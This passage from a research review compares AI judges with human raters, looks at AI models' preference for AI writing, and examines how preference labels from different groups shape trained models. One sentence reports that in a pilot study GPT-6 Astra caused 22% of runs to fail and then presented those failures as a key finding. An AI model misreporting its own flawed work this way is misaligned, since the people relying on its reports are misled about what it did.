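| Art or Artifice | AI and human, or both AI | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Both human | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena (public labels) | Both AI | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average | | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

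GPT-4o's average is below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because it almost always preferred the AI text in Synthetic Mirror. Without that dataset, its average is 49%. On LAMP, both AI judges disagreed with the professionals more often than they agreed, which random error alone would not produce. They tended to like what the professionals had edited out. In one example, a model praised its own paragraph for emotional depth and preferred it to one by Annie Ernaux, a Nobel laureate in literature.

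Pangram beat both AI judges on average without assessing quality, which shows a weakness in the benchmark. The detector did well because human text usually wins when the benchmark compares it with AI text. Some of the new reward model's success could also come from recognizing human text. Without Synthetic Mirror, its lead over o3 falls from ten points to about four. On Style Mimic, which contains no AI text, the two are level.

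Training on professional edits brought the reward model closer to professional writers' preferences, but it did no better than chance at predicting the public's choices in LM Arena.

Explanations did help in this study. A Llama 70B model trained only on which paragraph was better averaged 57.6%, and adding reasons for each verdict to the training data raised the average to 67–70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those reasons after the verdicts, imitating a few examples by two professional writers. So reasons written after the fact can help a larger model, which makes it less likely that the timing of the questionnaire fully explains the business-proposal result.

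*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests AI judges on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. AI models wrote both texts in each pair, so judges cannot choose by detecting which one is AI-written. The paired texts are also similar in length, grammatically correct and free of factual errors. Fourteen AI judges chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, and the best reached 68.7% in English. Conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, but a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% in English. A bias towards AI-written or longer text cannot explain the AI judges' poor results.

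*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the labels came from 11 professional evaluators who trained for eight hours on a shared scoring guide. They rated each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. This removes close calls but can keep pairs where one evaluator preferred the other text. The 53.9% therefore measures agreement with a trained majority on relatively clear cases, and professionals without this training might agree with one another less.

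All these AI judges date from 2025 or earlier, and o3 was already far ahead of GPT-4o on some datasets.

### A preference for AI writing

Newer judges still tend to prefer AI writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a missing section, such as the abstract or conclusion, for high-quality academic papers. The two models then compared these sections with the originals, which were of similar length. They preferred the AI version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

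That range includes cases where one company's model judged the other's writing, so the models were not simply favouring their own work. Using a judge from a different developer, a common precaution against self-preference, would not have solved the problem. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had found a similar tendency in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which more often chose academic papers and products that an AI had described. In peer review, such a judge could favour a paper because of how its abstract was written.

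The *Autoresearch* team assumed that the original sections were better because they came from good papers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested a similar assumption in fiction. Twenty-eight writers with Master of Fine Arts training and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, and 28 expert judges compared the results without knowing who had written them. The experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time when the models worked from prompts alone. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time, so an answer key that always favored the human text would be wrong for most of those comparisons.

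In the same experiment, 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing. An AI judge with the same preference could agree well with general readers but poorly with professional writers, much as GPT-4 agreed more closely with lay users in the dietetics study.

*Autoresearch* reversed its result by adjusting the judge's scoring criteria until the judge favoured human-written sections in a training set. The judge then scored the human versions higher on new papers too. Criteria derived from examples, rather than from specialists' descriptions of their standards, can therefore capture a difference between expert and AI writing. But the adjustment rewarded any criterion that separated the two, including signs of AI authorship unrelated to quality.

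The research that models produce is indirect evidence of the standards they might apply as judges. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked it to design one. It produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models also suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that judges research by the same standards it used to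 write it may overlook such a flaw when choosing the better of two reports.

More capable AI judges may still favor their own writing. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own output than weaker ones, and were sometimes more biased.

### Describing a story and judging it

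AI judges can match people closely when the task is to describe a story. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared an AI judge's labels with human labels on 100 stories. The judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. These figures are averages across seven labels, which include whether the story was complete, whether it followed the prompt, and its genre, tone and style, but not which story was better.

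High agreement is also easy to reach on some of the labels. The judge marked at least 98% of stories as coherent and on-prompt for all but one model in the main results, so a rater who always answered "yes" would agree with most careful raters nearly every time. Genre is a better test because it has nine categories. The judge agreed with people on genre 82.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 80.6% of the time. But the researchers caution that this comparison can favor the judge, because they compared it with the raters' combined answer and the raters only with one another.

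A second test shows that labeling each story's genre and tone correctly does not guarantee that an AI judge will match people's overall judgment. The researchers used the judge's labels to calculate how varied each model's stories were on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked people to rate variety from 1 to 5. Stories from the model DDPO scored far higher than those from DQO on the label-based measure (0.64 versus 0.38), but people rated the two almost equally (2.95 versus 2.82). People also rated the quality of DDPO's stories much lower (1.8 versus 4.0), and the researchers suggest that people are reluctant to credit variety when the stories are bad.

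### Which specialist a label should match

Training an AI judge to match one specialist makes sense when the developer wants that person's judgment. A literary magazine, for example, might want a judge that follows its fiction editor. The editor's earlier scores or edits are then the best training data. Having the editor score some items twice would show how consistent the editor is, and so how closely any AI judge could be expected to match.

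Majority labels make sense when a single decision has to serve everyone and much of the disagreement is careless error. They also make a judge look more accurate. Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank drafts, with three writers on each set, and found that their reward model's scores matched the majority preference more often than individual preferences. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two drafts 55% of the time when the scores were close and 80% when they were far apart. If the writers chose independently with those probabilities, the majority of three would prefer the higher-scoring draft about 57% and 90% of the time, so much of the higher agreement could come from pooling the votes. Majority labels also leave out any taste that only a minority of specialists share.

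Lin and colleagues favour judges that represent the spread of specialist opinion and can return several plausible verdicts instead of one. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) takes a related approach to fiction by training a separate preference model for each reader, although many of these readers had rated only a few texts.

Estimating how specialists' opinions are divided requires asking many of them. When opinion is evenly divided, a share estimated from three people has a standard error of 29 percentage points, and it takes 25 people to reduce that to ten points. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $100 to rank ten sets of three drafts, or $10 per set. At that rate, 25 rankings of one set would cost $250.

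The spread also depends on which specialists a developer recruits. If 80% of researchers but only 30% of IT professionals prefer proposal A, a panel of three researchers and six IT professionals, the mix in the business-proposal study, would on average give A 47% of the vote. A panel of six researchers and three IT professionals would give it 63%. Opinion surveys can use a census to weight each group, but there is no census of people with good taste in fiction or business ideas, so a developer who wants labels to reflect the spread has to decide whose opinions to include and how much each group should count.

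## Training experiments: whether the divergence reaches the trained model, and what reduces it

A mismatch between AI labels and human judgments affects users only if training passes it on to the model they talk to. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on labels from different sources and comparing the results. Most of these experiments vary which people supply the labels, and the few that compare human labels with AI labels measure only average preference.

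### How feedback from different groups changes a model

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses answered gender-related prompts and came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some bad ones. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed 85.3% of the time, counting even a one-point gap as a difference.

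Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, where they would normally be changes in odds. If that is the case here, when a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response at or above a given toxicity score, a man has about a 45% chance.

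The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train seven models on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' responses.

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
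| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and each was limited to the quality being rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings did not raise or lower a model's emotional-awareness score. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the female and male versions. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, so the choice of group mattered a good deal for emotional awareness.

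The scores don't show which model each group would prefer. GPT-4o mini, the judge, rated the models trained on Black participants' feedback as less emotionally aware, but Black participants might disagree. The judge matched human experts 85% of the time, but Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's labels for offensive language matched White annotators' labels better than Black annotators' in all five of their datasets. If the same is true of emotional awareness, the judge would tend to favour models trained on White participants' feedback. Asking members of each group to compare the two versions would show which they prefer.

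### Disagreement, rating scales and training method

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of handling disagreement over toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data explains some of the range in results, since requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. It does not explain why averaging did so well, because averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per response. Averaging does count the minority's scores, which a majority vote ignores. But it hides disagreement just as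 a majority label does, so the experiment is better evidence for counting every rating than for preserving the disagreement.

Finer rating scales also helped. The five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original answers. The two-point version had less data because they dropped neutral ratings from it.

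The training method had a larger effect. When models learned from toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses and reinforces those that score above their average, lowered toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. Even with DPO, adding the second goal shrank the toxicity reduction by about a third.

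### What earlier chat models gained and lost

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed four chat models through their training. Three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) had learned from GPT-4's preference labels, and one (Llama 2 Chat) from human labels. Before preference tuning, developers normally train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

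To test English dialects, the researchers gave models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word to another, and asked the models to guess the word. Before supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, accuracy was below 10% for speakers of US, Indian and Nigerian English, with gaps of about one percentage point. After both stages, the gap between dialects reached as much as 17.1 points, mostly because of supervised fine-tuning. In one model, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for US English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference tuning then changed little, apart from a further gain for US English in Zephyr.

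In other languages, the two stages together often helped. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. Results were mixed on a second test, which asked models to find answers in a passage. Zephyr got worse in six languages, and all four models got worse in Bengali. The example answers again seem to explain the pattern, since about 13% of Tülu's were in languages other than English, mostly by accident, and almost none were in Bengali.

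The models' survey answers moved toward US opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans', while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Because Llama 2 Chat was trained on human labels, AI labels can't be the only cause of such shifts. Meta did not release the version between Llama 2 Chat's two training stages, so Ryan and colleagues could not tell which stage caused the shift.

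Ryan and colleagues also found a bias in Starling's reward model that training did not pass on to the chat model. The reward model scored answers to 554 opinion questions about countries, such as which has the best flag, and its ranking of countries closely followed Americans' in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). Yet the chat model, which was trained with this reward model, ranked countries much as its base model had. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts rarely raised such questions, so the reward model's opinions had little chance to influence the chat model. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the chat model's preferences from how predictable each answer was to it, which also depends on how often a country's name appears in text.

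### Matched training on human and AI labels

The experiment by Lee and colleagues at Google remains the clearest matched comparison of models trained on human and AI labels. Raters preferred the two about equally, except on harmlessness, where they favoured the AI-label model. Their other tests show that an AI judge's agreement with human labels can be only loosely related to the trained model's performance. On summaries, a large judge agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time and a small one 62.7%. Compared with a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning, raters preferred the model trained with the large judge 71% of the time and the model trained with the small judge 68% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

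Random errors could explain why such a large drop in agreement did so little harm. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, and a judge copies their labels but reverses a random fifth of them. A then gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the labels and still wins. A judge that consistently favours B for some kind of request does more harm, because adding more of its labels reinforces the error. But in a separate test by Lee and colleagues, the closer of two sets of AI labels to human labels produced a significantly better model.

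Training on human and AI labels together gave no improvement over human labels alone. Reading the summaries, the researchers noticed that the human-label model sometimes invented details, such as the writer's age, while the AI-label model sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cites this experiment as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) adds that basic AI feedback has sometimes made models more harmless but less often correct.

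*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested labels inferred by a small classifier, called a probe, instead of an AI judge's verdicts. It compared models trained on these labels with models trained on the original human labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Four annotators made 250 comparisons for each pairing. The models trained on inferred labels did worse than those trained on the original labels when the training method was DPO, but better when it was IPO, a related method. Whether machine labels are good enough can therefore depend on the training method.

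None of these results shows how the models fared with different groups. Suppose a majority group makes up 80% of raters and prefers the AI-label model 55% of the time, while a minority group makes up the other 20% and prefers it 30% of the time. The overall win rate is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 50%, so the models appear tied even though the groups disagree. With 250 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about six percentage points. For a group that made only 50 of those comparisons, it is about 14 points, so even a breakdown by group would miss many real differences. The Banerjee experiment, which matched human and AI labels by budget, also doesn't show how the models fared with different groups of people, because an AI judge scored its results.

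### A more representative panel of raters

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a model improves when its raters resemble the public. They applied sortition, the lottery used to pick citizens' assemblies, to the PRISM dataset. The lottery chose 145 of 1,394 raters so that the panel roughly matched US adults on seven traits, including age, ethnicity, religion and education. They trained one Llama model on the panel's 5,737 comparisons and another on all 57,750. A third model used all the comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of being picked for the panel.

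GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed the constitution the public wrote for *Collective Constitutional AI*. The panel model, trained on a tenth of the data, beat the full-dataset model 61.8% of the time, while the weighted model beat the full-dataset model only 52.0% of the time.

The difference between those two results is hard to explain if the gain came mostly from representation. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted method gives the same training objective as the panel method does on average over many lotteries, so the weighted model should have gained nearly as much. Repetition could explain the difference instead. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel model trained on each comparison about 20 times and the full-dataset model trained on each one twice. However, the panel model still came first when the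 researchers retrained it for fewer steps, which weakens this explanation. The result may also be due to chance, since they drew only one panel. Training on several panels, and on groups of 145 raters picked without quotas, would separate these possibilities.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US study group, so the panel matched US demographics better than it represented US residents. The method also needs datasets that record who each rater is, and few do.

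### Dividing labels between people and AI

When human labels are expensive, a developer can save them for the comparisons where they help most. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimate, $1,000 buys about 770 human comparisons. The same money buys 10,000 AI comparisons at two cents each and about 615 human ones. Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, proposed a way to choose where the human labels go:

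1. Start with comparisons that have both a human and an AI label.
2. Build many training sets that mix the two kinds of label differently, train a reward model on each, and record its benchmark score.
3. Fit a model that predicts the score from the features of the comparisons that received human labels, such as how complex the request is and whether it raises a safety concern.
4. For new data, choose the mix with the highest predicted score, and send people the comparisons where a human label should add most.

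The prompts that gained most from human labels were moderately complex or raised a moderate safety concern, plausibly because AI judges already handle clear cases well and human annotators may also struggle with the hardest ones. But the method measures gains on a benchmark, and a benchmark with one correct answer per item can't show the benefit of recording a split in opinion. A developer worried about a particular group would need to measure gains by that group's judgments instead.

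Another option is to keep the AI labels but correct them using human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) does this with a small set of human labels and a larger set of AI labels, and reports that this approach produces better models than training on the two sets pooled together. In a simplified example, if an AI judge picks the longer response 80% of the time, and people labeling a random sample of the same comparisons pick it 60% of the time, the developer can estimate the judge's bias at 20 percentage points and subtract it. This brings the labels closer to the judgments of the people in the sample, so it may do little for a minority that the sample barely includes.

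Both approaches still produce one set of labels. The reward models that predict a spread address losses that better routing can't fix, as does the negatively correlated sampling that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used to diversify candidate responses.

### Turning survey answers into training data

Surveys record the views of people in many countries, but not in a form that preference training can use. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converts survey answers into about 500,000 comparisons between replies. It uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, chosen to match the national mix of age, sex and education, and keeps the questions about how people ought to behave. A language model reads a respondent's answers and writes a realistic request for advice, with one reply that fits the answers and one that doesn't. The reply that fits is treated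 as the preferred one, so the preference comes from a real person's survey answers even though an AI writes the text.

The researchers then trained a separate Llama 3.1 8B model for each of five countries and tested it on 900 workplace and social dilemmas. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, such as deference to authority, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, an international study of middle managers. Training reduced the average error, meaning the gap between the two sets of scores, by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%. In a comparison for India with equal amounts of data, training on real survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, while training on invented personas reduced it by 7.0%.

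Of the study's 176 evaluators, 104 compared the new models with the original. They picked the new model's response 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil was not significantly above chance. The other 72 evaluators compared the new models with a model trained on Community Alignment. They picked the new model's response 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil.

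These win rates probably overstate the everyday difference, because the researchers used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automated scores differed most. A bigger problem is that evaluators chose the response "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, rather than the one they would want, so a response that exaggerates a national trait could do well. If 65% of people in a country think someone should consult their parents before taking a job, a model that always gives this advice would be typical of the country, even though about a third of people there don't agree with the advice.

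The country models were also much more alike than the countries are, keeping only about 18% of the variation between national profiles. This makes the fall in error harder to interpret, because models can move closer to several countries by all moving in the same direction. Suppose two countries score 5 and 4 on some dimension and the original model scores 2.5. If the adapted models score 3.6 and 3.4, their errors fall from 2.5 to 1.4 and from 1.5 to 0.6, but they preserve only a fifth of the difference between the countries. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 30% of the variation, so DPO itself removes some of it.

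The training did not help on two dimensions. It moved scores for humane orientation further from the countries' own, and it hardly changed scores for gender equality, possibly because the original model's safety training discouraged less equal answers. The dataset reproduces whatever respondents said, including that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether a model that adopts such views represents a country faithfully or reproduces a harmful bias.

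### Small reward models trained on cultural norms

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models to recognise culturally appropriate behaviour. It collected about 1,600 norms from existing datasets and used language models to turn them into 4,192 social situations across 19 cultures that don't state the norm. In one, a colleague in Germany receives a farewell gift, and the norm is to open it straight away. Various models wrote responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored them from 1 to 5. The reward models were therefore trained on AI preference labels, but the judge was given the written norm for each situation.

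In the tests, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses. On the researchers' own benchmark, picking at random gave an average score of 3.60. The best general reward model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 3.83, while the CRISP models reached 3.87 with 0.6 billion parameters and 3.92 with 4 billion. The margins are small, and the same AI judge supplied the training labels and the test scores. A second benchmark, CultureForest, is better evidence because it has its own scoring method. There the larger CRISP model scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random picking, and all seven general reward models did worse than random.

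General reward models seem to reward politeness more than adherence to the cultural norm. In the German example, they gave a higher score to a response that thanked everyone warmly and saved the gift for later. This resembles the CARB result that weaker reward models' scores depend more on wording than on cultural content.

Training chatbots against the two kinds of reward model produced larger differences. These are the CultureForest scores:

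| Model | Before training | General reward model | CRISP | CRISP with norm check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 24.0 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 29.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.9 | 31.9 | 51.8 | 53.7 |

The norm check is a second model that rewards the chatbot for basing its reasoning on the relevant norm. CRISP helped the weakest chatbot most and did not help Qwen3-8B on this benchmark, though it improved all three chatbots on the researchers' own benchmark. Scores collapsed under the general reward model, but the cause may not be entirely cultural. That reward model improved Qwen3-4B on the other benchmark, and Yuan and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's small drop with the norm check mainly to badly formatted answers. Bad formatting could also explain part of the larger drops.

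A norm from a dataset is at best a common expectation, and many people in the country don't follow it. Yuan and colleagues warn against using the models to make assumptions about individuals based on their culture.

### When adaptation replaces a default with a stereotype

A model given only a user's background can do little but infer the user's views from the group's. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by prompting seven models, without training them, to answer 55 World Values Survey questions as each of 1,000 real respondents. Adding a profile with details such as age, education and continent improved the match with respondents' actual answers for five of the models. GPT-5.1's average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

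The improvement came with a shift toward each group's typical answers. The researchers counted how often a model's answers were closer to those typical answers than the person's own answers were. Answers from another random member of the group would be closer about 50% of the time. GPT-5.1's were closer 80.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's 83.2%. Even Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell when it saw a profile, reached 69.4%.

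Accurate prediction would produce part of this effect. If a model knows only that someone is 45 and has a degree, predicting the group's typical answer keeps the expected error low, and an ideal predictor would also score far above 50%. The harm comes from treating the prediction as the person's own view, for example by using it to label which response that person would prefer.

Zhong and colleagues propose using a person's conversations instead of a profile. When they replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, the average pull toward the group's typical answers fell from 66.2% to 43.8%. But GPT-5.1's correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.539 with the career conversation and 0.574 with the investment one. Both were lower than when the model had no information about the user.
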